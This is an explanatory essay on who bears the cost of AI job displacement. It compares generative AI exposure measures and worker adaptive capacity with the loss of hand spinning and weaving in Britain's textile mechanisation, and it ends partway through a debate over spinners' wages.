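# Who Bears the Cost of AI Job Displacement, Compared with Textile Mechanisation

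## Textile mechanisation in Britain and how machines change the demand for labour

Textile mechanisation was the shift from hand spinning and hand weaving to machines, most of them in factories, during the British Industrial Revolution. It began in cotton in the 1760s and spread to wool and flax, and by 1850 machines wove almost all cotton cloth. Economists have long treated it as the standard example of technology taking over people's work. Since the arrival of generative AI such as ChatGPT, some of them have studied it again for clues about jobs today.

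Displacement means the loss of work because a machine or program takes over its tasks, whether employers dismiss people or hire fewer of them. Few people doubt that mechanisation eventually made Britain richer. The questions relevant to AI are who lost work, who got the new work, where, and how many years passed in between.

### How people made cloth before 1770

Making cloth takes two main steps. A spinner draws out loose fibres of cotton, wool or flax and twists them into yarn. A weaver then stretches lengthwise threads (the warp) on a loom and passes a crosswise thread (the weft) over and under them with a shuttle.

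Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, describes the work at a spinning wheel. With her right hand, the spinner turned the wheel, which drove a spindle by a belt. With her left, she pulled a loose strand of cotton away from the spindle to thin it. She then shifted her left hand so that the strand slipped off the spindle's tip once per turn, which twisted it. When the thread was strong enough, she let it wind onto the spindle and began again. She could make only one thread at a time, so the trade needed many spinners, up to ten for every handloom weaver according to the economic historian Burnette. Because men did not spin, most textile workers were women, even though more men than women worked as weavers.

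Workers did nearly all of this in cottages. Most families could not afford the raw material, so a merchant supplied it and paid a piece rate, per pound spun or per length woven, when the worker returned the yarn or cloth. Historians call this the putting-out system.

In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider found payments to 69 named spinners over 32 weeks in an Essex clothier's cashbook from 1758–59. One of them, Widow Watson, brought back 63 pounds of yarn, never more than two pounds at a time. The clothier, Thomas Griggs, had a quoted rate for each job but usually paid less, depending on the state of trade. At one point he paid about seven pence a pound for work with a nominal rate of around ten. So in a bad year, a spinner's pay fell long before her work ran out. A merchant who no longer wanted hand-spun yarn could stop giving out wool without dismissing anyone,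 and the lost work would not appear in any list of the unemployed.

### The machines

| Machine and inventor | Date | What it did | Power | Whose task it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle (John Kay) | 1733 | Shot the weft across the loom at the pull of a cord | Hand | The second weaver on wide cloth |
| Spinning jenny (James Hargreaves) | about 1764 | Spun soft weft yarn on many spindles at once | Hand | Women and children at the wheel |
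| Water frame (Richard Arkwright) | 1769 | Spun strong warp yarn in one continuous motion | Water, later steam | Hand spinners, including those who spun linen warps |
| Mule (Samuel Crompton) | 1779 | Spun both warp and weft, coarse or fine | Hand, then partly water or steam from the 1790s | Hand spinners, then jenny spinners |
| Power loom (Edmund Cartwright, William Horrocks) | First design 1780s, usable 1802, common by the 1830s | Wove cloth | Mainly steam | Handloom weavers |
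| Self-acting mule (Richard Roberts) | 1825–30 | Did the winding that a mule spinner had guided by hand | Steam | Skilled male mule spinners, at least in intention |

The flying shuttle's dates fit badly with the familiar account, repeated by Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, that better weaving equipment raised demand for yarn and so prompted the invention of spinning machines. Lancashire's cotton weavers made little use of Kay's shuttle before the mid-1760s, when Hargreaves was already working on the spinning jenny, and most of their cloth was too narrow to gain much from it.

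The jenny copied the spinner's movements, with a sliding bar and clamps in place of her left hand. The bar pulled out a whole row of strands together, while a single wheel turned all the spindles. Early jennies had 12 spindles and stood in people's homes, and some cottage spinners bought their own. Jennies with 24 spindles soon became normal, then ones with 80, which were better suited to workshops. According to Allen, workshop jennies had displaced the cottage ones by 1790. Hargreaves's neighbours seem to have foreseen this, as they broke into his house and smashed the machine and much of his furniture.

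Arkwright's frame was a factory machine from early on. The mule combined features of the jenny and the frame, and it became the dominant machine. Arkwright estimated in 1784 that English cotton spinners had about 4,000 mule spindles. Crompton's 1811 survey counted 4.2 million, nine-tenths of the total. Crompton was petitioning Parliament for a reward at the time, and Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) suspect in *After the great inventions* that he played down the rival machines, but the shift to the mule is undisputed.

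According to Acemoglu and Johnson, whose figures are often repeated, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s, 2,000 on Crompton's first mule, and 300 on the power-assisted mules of about 1795. The 50,000 hours probably apply to very fine yarn of a kind that few English cottagers made. At Widow Watson's pace, spinning 100 pounds of wool would have taken about a year, or some 3,000 hours if she worked sixty a week, and cotton was slower to spin than wool, but not seventeen times slower. Maw and colleagues also conclude, from 1,465 newspaper advertisements for new and second-hand spinning machinery, that historians have overstated the gain from the first switch to machines. More of the gain came later, as machines grew bigger and faster and needed fewer people to mind them.

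Weaving took much longer to mechanise. Cartwright proposed a mechanical loom in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it without ever making it profitable. Horrocks's loom of 1802 was the first profitable one, although Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that it laid 35 weft threads a minute averaged over the day, against 65 for a good handloom weaver. It could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, the women who worked it earned less than hand weavers, and a new machine for stiffening the warp with flour paste let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. Power looms then became faster, reaching about 76 threads a minute with Roberts's loom of 1822, 130 in the early 1840s and 200 by 1860.

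Allen's estimates for cotton show how far apart the two shocks were:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% |
| 1792 | 95,000 | none in regular use | about 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Machines had taken over most cotton spinning by the 1790s, but the number of handloom weavers was still rising a quarter of a century later. The spinners and weavers who lost their work to machines were therefore mostly different people, a generation apart, and the mechanisation of spinning greatly benefited weavers.

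### Three effects on the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. A new technology can change the demand for workers by taking over tasks they do, making production cheaper, or creating new tasks.

The displacement effect occurs when machines take over workers' tasks. Employers then need fewer people for the same output, and a smaller share of the industry's earnings goes to labour. Hand spinning is the clearest textile case. In an account from 1794, reproduced by Fordham University, the writer estimated that a wife and four children had been able to add six or seven shillings a week to the family's income by spinning. Once the machines came, the family had only the father's pay.

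Cheaper production also pushes demand for labour up, which economists call the productivity effect. If the price of a product falls and customers buy a lot more of it, the industry grows and hires people for the work machines cannot yet do. In the 1780s, spinning mills produced large amounts of cheap yarn that only people could weave into cloth, and the number of cotton handloom weavers rose more than sixfold in forty years. Their earnings rose too, in a boom that historians call the golden age of the handloom weaver. The size of the effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, and buyers of British cotton at home and abroad responded very strongly. The effect would be much smaller in an industry whose customers already have all they want.

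Allen argues that weavers' high pay during the boom made a clumsy power loom worth using. He calculates that Horrocks's loom, with the warp-stiffening machine, broke even at 33 threads a minute, just under the speed it reached. If weavers had earned only what they did around 1770, relative to building labourers, the loom would have needed about 70, a speed engineers did not reach until nearly two decades later. Evidence from Ulster gives his argument some support. Linen weavers there still worked by hand in the 1840s, when labour was cheap, although a power loom could have done the work with small changes. Manufacturers brought in power looms after the Famine had cut the population and pushed up wages. The argument is less secure for spinning. Allen makes it about the jenny too, but Humphries and Schneider dispute it because the payments they collected show low wages for spinners and no great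 rise before the machines arrived.

New tasks are work that a technology creates and that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call their effect the reinstatement effect, because it gives labour back a place in production. Allen's costings for a mill with 100 power looms in 1818 include an engineer, three mechanics and a bookkeeper, none of whom a cottage weaver needed. The engineer and the bookkeeper each earned 27 shillings a week, about two and a half times a power-loom weaver's wage. But these were only five jobs in a mill with around fifty weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson think that new tasks mattered little before the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. Allen would give them more weight, pointing to a large growth in middle-class jobs during the period, though he too links them mainly to the rise in real wages from around the 1840s.

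Productivity gains from machines do not necessarily offset the displacement of workers. Output per worker can rise sharply while the value of an additional worker falls, because an extra worker adds little cloth in a mill full of machines. Employers base hiring and pay on what that extra worker adds, so higher average output may not bring more jobs or better wages.

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this view in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy*. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that he formed his first opinion while mechanised spinning was greatly increasing the number of weavers, and changed it when weavers' pay collapsed. No document proves this, but the timing is suggestive, and it shows how much judgements about machinery's effect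 on labour depend on the decade considered.

The effect of machines on the demand for labour also depends on place. Acemoglu and Johnson say that weaving took in many former spinners. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, finds that the factory districts had far too little new work for the roughly 8 percent of the population who had spun, and that women in many parishes still lacked regular work in the 1830s. Both can be true. The writer of 1794 remarked that spinning had been available in every county, whereas the weaving boom and the mills were concentrated in a few.

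### How far the episode can serve as a precedent for AI

In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) make the fullest case for looking back. They argue that the century after 1750 may have seen more displacement than any period since, so if AI does what its developers expect, data from the last fifty years will be a poor guide. In their thought experiment, an economist in 1750 with perfect statistics on the recent past and all the modern methods would still have failed to predict the next hundred years.

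Schneider and Vipond also argue that AI resembles the early textile machines in what it replaces. Those machines replaced muscle and dexterity, and AI developers aim to replace pattern recognition and routine decisions, whereas the computers of the late twentieth century mostly helped people do their jobs. This seems the weakest part of the case, partly because it rests on what developers are trying to do. AI is also less specialised. A mule could only spin, which is why weaving boomed. The same AI program can draft a letter, write code and answer a customer, so it may also be able to do the work that grows around the tasks it automates. They mention writers who fear that machines will do whatever new work AI creates.

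Their best argument for studying the Industrial Revolution is that it is over. Displacement from recent technology is still under way, and its effects are hard to separate from those of growing trade and the movement of jobs abroad. Historians of the Industrial Revolution can in principle trace its effects from the first machine to the workers' grandchildren, and newly digitised censuses have made this much easier.

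Good records begin too late to cover the loss of hand spinning. The British census did not list individual occupations until 1841, when hand spinning was long gone, and Burnette notes that enumerators that year were told not to bother recording the occupations of wives who assisted their husbands without wages. There are no national unemployment figures for the period, so Schneider had to work from more than 200 written sources, above all the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to a government inquiry into poor relief in 1834. These sources can show that work for women was scarce in a given village, but they cannot give an unemployment rate.

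It is also hard to separate the effects of machines from those of enclosure, in which landowners took over common land. The largest wave of enclosures came in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, and it deprived many village women of a cow and free fuel at about the time they lost their spinning work. Some of the poverty that observers blamed on machines must have come from enclosure.

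The mechanisation of spinning is only one case, and an extreme one. Schneider calls it a cautionary tale but also says it is atypical, because few technologies have affected so large a share of the workforce or raised output per worker more than a hundredfold in seventy years. Schneider and Vipond count only a handful of studies, for any period, that measure technological unemployment, the lasting lack of work that labour-saving technology causes. Historians also disagree on what to measure. Some use the term only when unemployment rises across the whole economy, while others use it when people lose their jobs for good, even if somebody else gets a new one. Under the first definition, there was no technological unemployment if a mill in Manchester hired a boy for each woman who stopped spinning in Suffolk, so that definition is not much use for working out who bears the cost.

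## How exposure to generative AI is measured

Nobody can yet count the people who will lose work to generative AI, so researchers count the tasks in each job that a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) could do or speed up. They call the result the job's exposure. A high score is a reason to look closely at a job, but it does not mean the job will disappear.

Most of the exposure figures in public debate go back to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rated the tasks of nearly every occupation in the United States. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The paper's final version appeared in 2024, and economists were still using the scores in 2026.

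### Scoring an office clerk

The method starts with a list. O*NET, a database of the US Department of Labor, breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks.

Raters judged whether access to a language model would cut the time an average worker needs for each task by at least half, without a drop in quality that the person receiving the work would notice or care about. They labelled a task E1, direct exposure, if a chatbot alone would be enough. They labelled it E2 if a chatbot alone would fall short but it was easy to imagine software built on it that would be enough, such as a program that searches a company's own files. Tasks that met neither condition were labelled E0, no exposure. Raters labelled tasks that need image recognition E3, then treated them as E2.

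"GPTs are GPTs" assumed a model that is primitive by today's standards. It took in and produced text, handled about 2,000 words of context, and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it.

The last step turns the labels into a number. An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. O*NET marks tasks as core or supplemental, and core tasks count double:

exposure = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

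The calculation below is for a simplified office clerk with six tasks, fewer than O*NET lists. The labels follow the examples in the raters' instructions.

| Task | Label | Score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft routine letters and memos | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Search the firm's files to answer enquiries | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy details from scanned forms into a database | E3, treated as E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
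| Open, sort and deliver the post | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Proofread documents | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the photocopier stocked and running | E0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10 | 5 |

The clerk's exposure is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 percent. The example was designed to match the real score. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) lists general office clerks at 50 percent and secretaries at 59. Three-tenths of the weighted list passes the test with a chatbot alone, and another four-tenths would pass if somebody built the right software, so the score does not mean that AI can do half of the clerk's work.

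Eloundou and colleagues classed about 15 percent of tasks nationally as directly exposed, and between 47 and 56 percent as exposed once they included software that others might build on the models. When they counted tasks that need such software as half exposed, 80 percent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half.

The half point given to E2 tasks greatly affects how many workers count as exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the 2023 labels to count the Americans in jobs that score above 50 percent. The total is 36.2 million with the usual half point, 5.5 million if E2 tasks score zero, and 74.1 million if they score a full point. No data can settle which is right, because the choice is about how much credit to give today for software that does not exist yet. Any headline number of "exposed workers" depends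 on this choice, but few of the people who quote one mention it.

The labels are also less reliable than the arithmetic makes them look. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, both labelled the tasks and agreed on about two-thirds of them. Their averages for whole occupations agreed better. The human raters were the researchers themselves, along with contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew a lot about chatbots but often little about the jobs. On the broadest version of the measure, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the human raters rated only 15 that way.

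### Measures of actual use

Other measures record what people already do with AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in March 2026. Its economists Massenkoff and McCrory sorted a large sample of Claude's work-related traffic by O*NET task. A task counts as covered only if it appears at least 100 times and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it E1 or E2. It gets full weight if Claude did the task on its own, and half weight if a person and Claude worked on it together. A job's "observed exposure" is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

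Suppose that only the letters and the proofreading in the clerk's list appear often enough, and that clerks work with the program on both. If the weights in the table represent working time, the clerk's observed exposure is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent, compared with a theoretical score of 50 percent.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while Claude's actual use covered 33 percent. For office and administrative work, the theoretical figure was 90 percent. Coverage was higher in some individual jobs, at 75 percent for computer programmers and 67 percent for data entry keyers. Three in ten workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had jobs with no coverage.

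Usage data are a better guide to the present than raters' opinions, but they are incomplete. Anthropic's data cover only its own customers, many of whom write software. A law firm that uses a specialised legal program does not appear in them. A task rated E0 in 2023 can never count as covered, so the usage measure also repeats some of the mistakes in the ratings that people use it to check.

The two approaches give conflicting results for clerical work. According to a Brookings review of the research, several clerical and office jobs rank high on exposure but low on current use. Either offices are slow to adopt the tools, in which case job losses may still come, or the raters overestimated how much of the work a chatbot can do. The available data do not show which explanation is right, though evidence on data entry keyers weighs somewhat against overestimation. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic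 also accounted for how often Claude succeeded and still found it proficient in large parts of that job.

### What a score leaves open

Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them. Usage data show whether people work with a program or hand tasks over to it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that people worked with the program in 52 percent of work uses on Claude's website, down from 57 percent a year earlier, and handed the task over in the rest. But working with a program can also reduce jobs. A clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot may get through twice as many, and the office may then need one clerk where it had two.

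The effect of AI exposure on employment depends heavily on how the exposure is spread across a job's tasks. Commenting on an early draft of Manning and Aguirre's paper, Papanikolaou (2025) contrasts two cases in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*. Automatic switching took over all of a telephone operator's tasks, and demand for operators collapsed, whereas a program that files expense claims for economists takes over one small task, and the economists spend the time on something else. In research with Hampole and others, he found that higher average exposure reduced employment in an occupation, but the loss was smaller where the exposure fell on only a few tasks.

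The standard formula does not capture this difference. A job in which every task is E2 scores 50 percent, as does a job in which half the tasks are E1 and half are E0. By Papanikolaou's argument, a worker in the first job is at greater risk because she has no unexposed tasks to move into.

The order of tasks also matters. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Demirer and others in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps and firms repackage the remaining steps into new jobs. Two of the clerk's tasks, searching files and answering the enquiry, form one such run. Measuring each task separately will give the wrong exposure for jobs like the clerk's.

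Exposure scores also don't measure adoption. The raters gave the top score to a task in which medical staff authorise drug refills. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that Claude could help with this task, but they never saw anyone use it that way. Law, existing software and the need for a person to check the result all slow adoption. The Brookings review reported that fewer than a fifth of US firms used AI in any form at the time. By December 2026 the share was a quarter, according to Census Bureau data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

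Exposure scores are based on lists of tasks and contain no information about customers. They therefore cannot show whether people will buy a lot more letters, reports and software if these become cheaper, as they did with cotton cloth.

### A spinner and a weaver in 1770

The history of textile mechanisation shows how these gaps can affect a forecast. Someone applying the same test in 1770 would have assessed the spinning jenny and Arkwright's water frame.

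The spinner spent nearly all her time drawing and twisting yarn. Even a 12-spindle jenny cut the time for soft weft yarn by far more than half, so spinning weft is E1. Strong warp yarn needed the water frame, which was no use without a mill, so spinning warp is E2. Fetching the wool and carrying back the yarn are E0, but took little time. Her score is well above 50 percent, and it would have been a good warning, since most of her paid work disappeared within a generation.

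A handloom weaver in 1770 set up the warp, threw the shuttle, mended broken threads and took the cloth to the merchant. No machine of the time did any of this, and Kay's flying shuttle helped mainly on wide cloth, so his exposure score would be close to zero. That score would be accurate but of very little use for predicting his future. Handloom weaving then boomed because mechanised spinning made yarn cheap, and the weaver's score does not include the spinner's exposure. The power loom later took over weaving too.

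Repeating the exercise in 1802, when Horrocks's loom arrived, would still have rated the handloom weaver E0, or no exposure, because the loom did not halve the time needed to weave cloth. A power-loom weaver and an assistant, with two of those looms, wove only slightly faster than one good handloom weaver, so the labour needed per yard had not fallen. The loom still made money because it ran for long hours and the women who worked it were paid less. The test would first have been met by Roberts's loom of 1822, when two looms would have more than doubled a handloom weaver's output, and then only if the assistant's labour is not counted. By that time the number of handloom weavers was near its peak and about to fall.

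Exposure scores measure how much time a tool saves the current worker, but employers care about the cost of the finished work and may prefer a slower process that uses lower-paid workers.

Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks on any of their measures in 34 occupations, including roofers' helpers, stonemasons and dishwashers. Like the weavers, some of these workers may gain if cheaper office work makes the rest of the economy richer, then lose if robots improve. A score of zero doesn't show when that loss would come. Ratings of desk jobs are likely to go out of date much sooner than a rating of weaving made in 1770, which would have held for about fifty years. The 2023 ratings started to go out of date within three.

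### How earlier forecasts fared

The best-known forecast of the previous decade was *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. Experts judged whether machines could do the work in occupations they felt confident about, and a statistical model then estimated the probability for the rest. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

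Thirteen years later nothing like that has happened. Massenkoff and McCrory put overall US unemployment at about 4 percent in early 2026. But the two decades run until 2033, and Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines would be technically able to do, not predicting layoffs. The more instructive failure is in which jobs they rated high-risk. Eloundou and colleagues found a slightly negative relationship between their own scores and the 2013 ones, holding other measures constant. Frey and Osborne's high-risk jobs included a great deal of physical work, which language models barely affect, and these models turned out to be good at writing, translating and programming.

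Other forecasts have a similar record. Massenkoff and McCrory note that one widely cited study judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to being moved abroad, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. The US government's occupational forecasts got the direction of change right but were hardly more accurate than extending the past trend.

Lund and colleagues describe a study in which Frank and others compared a decade's worth of exposure scores. The scores correlated weakly with one another, in some cases negatively, and none predicted the risk of unemployment well on its own. A weighted combination of five frameworks, including Frey and Osborne's, worked better, accounting for about 30 percent of the variation between occupations.

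It is early to judge the current scores. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, and thought their method would have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Jobs with more observed exposure have slightly weaker official growth projections, by 0.6 points for every 10 points of coverage, but there is no such link with the 2023 ratings alone. Payroll records suggest that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is falling, but the Brookings review cites evidence that job advertisements in exposed occupations were already declining in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose.

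### How fast the 2023 ratings aged

The raters imagined a model that could not browse the web or open a file. In their 2026 re-rating, Mouchel and colleagues assumed an AI agent that can do both and can use ordinary office programs through the worker's own account. Seven openly available models, supplied with recent news and research passages, rated all 18,796 tasks in the current O*NET, judging each task by its most time-consuming part.

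Direct exposure rose in six of the seven models, but the share of tasks classed as needing additional software fell from 41 percent to between 12 and 24 percent, depending on the model. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), which uses a similar method, gives two reasons: agents can now do some of these tasks without extra software, and raters who have to consider physical and in-person requirements reject many borderline cases. It describes old scores as "dated measurements of a moving capability frontier".

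The new ratings can raise or lower the count of exposed workers, depending on how much credit they give to tasks that AI could help with only through unbuilt software. If these tasks get no credit, the new ratings put 13.9 million Americans in jobs that are more than 50 percent exposed, compared with 5.5 million under the old ratings. With full credit, the count is 48.7 million, compared with 74.1 million. With the usual half credit, the totals are close, at 39.0 million and 36.2 million, but the ratings of some individual jobs changed a lot. In a version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match Claude usage, the exposure of court reporters fell from 96 to 21 percent, while that of paralegals rose from 53 to 86 percent and that of market research analysts from 50 to 89 percent.

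The old scores still separate desk work from physical work well, but they are poor at ranking desk jobs against one another. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares them with three recent models' ratings of how far AI could learn each task. The correlation was about 0.92 across all jobs but fell to around 0.4 among the tasks that remained after each model had set aside the physical ones. The two sets of ratings do not measure quite the same thing, which explains some of the gap, but Mouchel and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Among tasks that the 2023 raters had considered feasible, the ratings were barely better than chance at identifying those for which people now use Claude.

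Repeating the exercise with newer models does not fix this. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which Yin and others gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models' estimates of average exposure differed 3.6-fold.

A different approach is to give AI systems real work and see whether the result is acceptable. The Remote Labor Index does this with projects from professional remote work. Lund and colleagues note that when the index came out in October 2025, the best agents completed 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had reached 41.3 percent.

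Exposure scores cannot reflect a change like that. A task that a chatbot could speed up by half in 2023 already scored 1, the maximum, and it still scores 1 if an agent now does all of it unsupervised, though the two situations are very different for a worker. The index covers only projects that people can do remotely, and its 41 percent figure can't be read as a share of jobs, because some work, such as a receptionist's, isn't divided into projects. But for work that is, the 2023 ratings now understate what AI can do on its own.

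### Workers who could manage losing the job

Two people with the same exposure may face very different losses if the job does go. Manning and Aguirre tried to measure this with an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could manage a job loss. It covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of the US workforce, and combines four things:

- Savings: the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
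- Transferable skills: how closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large and likely to grow.
- Local jobs: how dense the labour market is in the places where people in the occupation live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation.

Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations. A score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75 percent of US workers. For exposure, they used the 2023 ratings and the half-point formula.

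Exposure and adaptive capacity were positively correlated (0.502), mainly because people in exposed jobs tend to have more savings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 percent of those covered, are in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter least able to adapt. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in a companion article for the Brookings Institution, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, that 86 percent of these 6.1 million are women.

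| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
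| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

Office clerks and the two groups of secretaries in the table make up about five million of the 6.1 million. The total depends on the cut-off, which excludes nearly a million receptionists only because their score of 30 is a little above the bottom quarter.

These workers live almost everywhere. Across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, their share of employment averages 3.9 percent, and in nine areas out of ten it lies between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. The share is highest, at up to 6.9 percent, in places where a university or a state government employs many clerks. Manning and Aguirre's examples include the college towns of Laramie in Wyoming, Huntsville in Texas and Stillwater in Oklahoma, and the state capitals of Springfield in Illinois, Carson City in Nevada and Frankfort in Kentucky. Some small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma also have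 high shares. San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco are below average, though the largest cities have the most such workers. The geographic spread of clerical work is more like that of hand spinning, which people did in every county, than that of the factory trades.

Papanikolaou thinks the question is important but has reservations about the answer. He points out that an occupation and the people in it can fare differently. He and his co-authors followed the earnings of individual American workers from 1980 to 2010. Where new technology raised demand for an occupation, newcomers earned more, but those already in it lost a little on average. Older and relatively well-paid workers lost the most, probably because their pay reflected skills that were worth less elsewhere. So some of the 26.5 million may lose more than the word "adaptive" implies, even if their savings help them cope. He also questions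 the exclusion of housing, which is how many households save, and the equal weights, which he would like to see replaced with weights based on evidence of what helps people after a job loss.

The 6.1 million figure also depends on how the 2023 ratings rank desk jobs against each other, which is where they are weakest. In addition, office and administrative work is one of the groups whose exposure fell most in the usage-adjusted re-rating by Mouchel and colleagues. It seems fairly secure that clerical workers are the vulnerable group, since they stay at the bottom when Manning and Aguirre build the index in other ways, but the size of the group is much less certain.

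The other problem is that most evidence on what helps displaced workers comes from isolated events, such as a factory closing while similar employers nearby stay open. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that this evidence may not apply if AI affects many related occupations at once. In their example, if clerks all moved into child care, they would change the prospects of everyone already working there. Spinners in the 1780s were in that position, since in many villages a woman who needed other work was looking for the same jobs as her neighbours.

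## The loss of hand spinning and the division of machine work between women and men

The spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s took work almost entirely from women and children. Schneider (*Past & Present*, 2026) estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, some 8 percent of the population, spun for pay around 1770. Spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside farming. In 1851, less than 1 percent of the population worked in factory jobs directly created by the new technology, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs.

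On these figures, about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed to find a different kind of work. It is hard to establish how many did, and historians also disagree about how much the spinners had to lose.

### What a spinner made and earned

Historians can estimate the number of spinners by dividing the amount of fibre Britain used in a year by the amount one spinner could spin in that time. If they assume spinners worked twice as fast as they really did, their estimate will be half the true number.

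For a long time, the usual assumption was that a hand spinner produced a pound of yarn a day. This figure may come from Frederick Eden, who investigated the lives of the poor in the 1790s and wrote that single women spun that much. Humphries and Schneider tested it against the records of workhouses, spinning schools, charities and merchants, which show how much yarn people produced and often when they brought it back.

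| Where the spinners worked | Dates | Fibre | Average pounds a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workhouse in Ely | 1736–39 | Wool, fine yarn | 1.12 |
| Parish scheme in Marlborough | 1752–55 | Cotton | 1.52 |
| Charity in Northamptonshire | 1742–43 | Flax | 1.94 |
| Spinning school in Lincolnshire | 1787 | Wool | 1.94 |
| At home, for the clothier Thomas Griggs | 1758–59 | Wool | 3.36 |
| Town enterprise in Newbury | 1628–30 | Wool, low-grade yarn | 10.48 |

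Newbury is the exception because its spinners made the poor-quality yarn used for the edges of cloth. Elsewhere, only the very best spinners could produce four pounds a week. Humphries and Schneider estimated weekly output at 2.5 pounds for wool and cotton and 2.1 for flax, less than half the old assumption.

Pay was low too. Most spinners earned three or four pence a day, or between 1s 6d and 2s for a six-day week. In the 1750s spinners earned on average less than three-fifths of what women earned in casual day work. The six or seven shillings a week in the account of 1794 came to less than three pence a day for each of the family's five spinners. Many other commentators were more optimistic, but the wages in account books were about a third lower than those that travellers and pamphleteers reported, after allowing for differences in date, fibre and type of worker.

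As demand for yarn grew during the eighteenth century, merchants could avoid raising pay by sending fibre further out, to villages where women had little other paid work. John Hart, a sailcloth maker in Warrington, had about 8,000 spinners in 1756 and employed thirty people to distribute flax around the country. Merchants also bought yarn from workhouses and charity schools, where labour was cheap. James Oakes of Suffolk wined and dined the guardians of one workhouse to keep its contract. The Suffolk yarn makers met once a year in a wool hall to fix the rate, so a spinner could not get a better one from a rival. Many of these women had few other ways to earn money even while the trade was growing, and fewer when it collapsed.

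These wages are central to the argument over whether expensive labour prompted the invention of the machines. By Allen's figures, spinners' daily pay rose from six pence in 1700 to eight in 1750 and twelve in the early 1770s, just as the machines appeared. In *Spinning their wheels* (2018), Allen objected that Humphries and Schneider do not know how many hours their spinners worked, and so cannot tell whether spinning was cheap or expensive per hour. He added that their output figures come mainly from schools and charities, which took people in because they were unproductive. Humphries and Schneider replied in *Losing the Thread* (2020) with more than 1,500 new observations that again showed low pay, and pointed out that Allen had by then left the twelve-pence figure out of his calculations.

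Allen has a point about the schools and charities, since the spinners who worked for Griggs, an ordinary merchant, produced about a third more than the 2.5 pounds a week that Humphries and Schneider treat as normal. But that is still only a little over half a pound a day. Allen's objection about hours supports his theory less than it seems to, because merchants paid by the pound, so a pound cost them the same whether it took one day or two. A rising price per pound might have pushed them towards machines, but the price fell slightly after adjusting for the cost of living.

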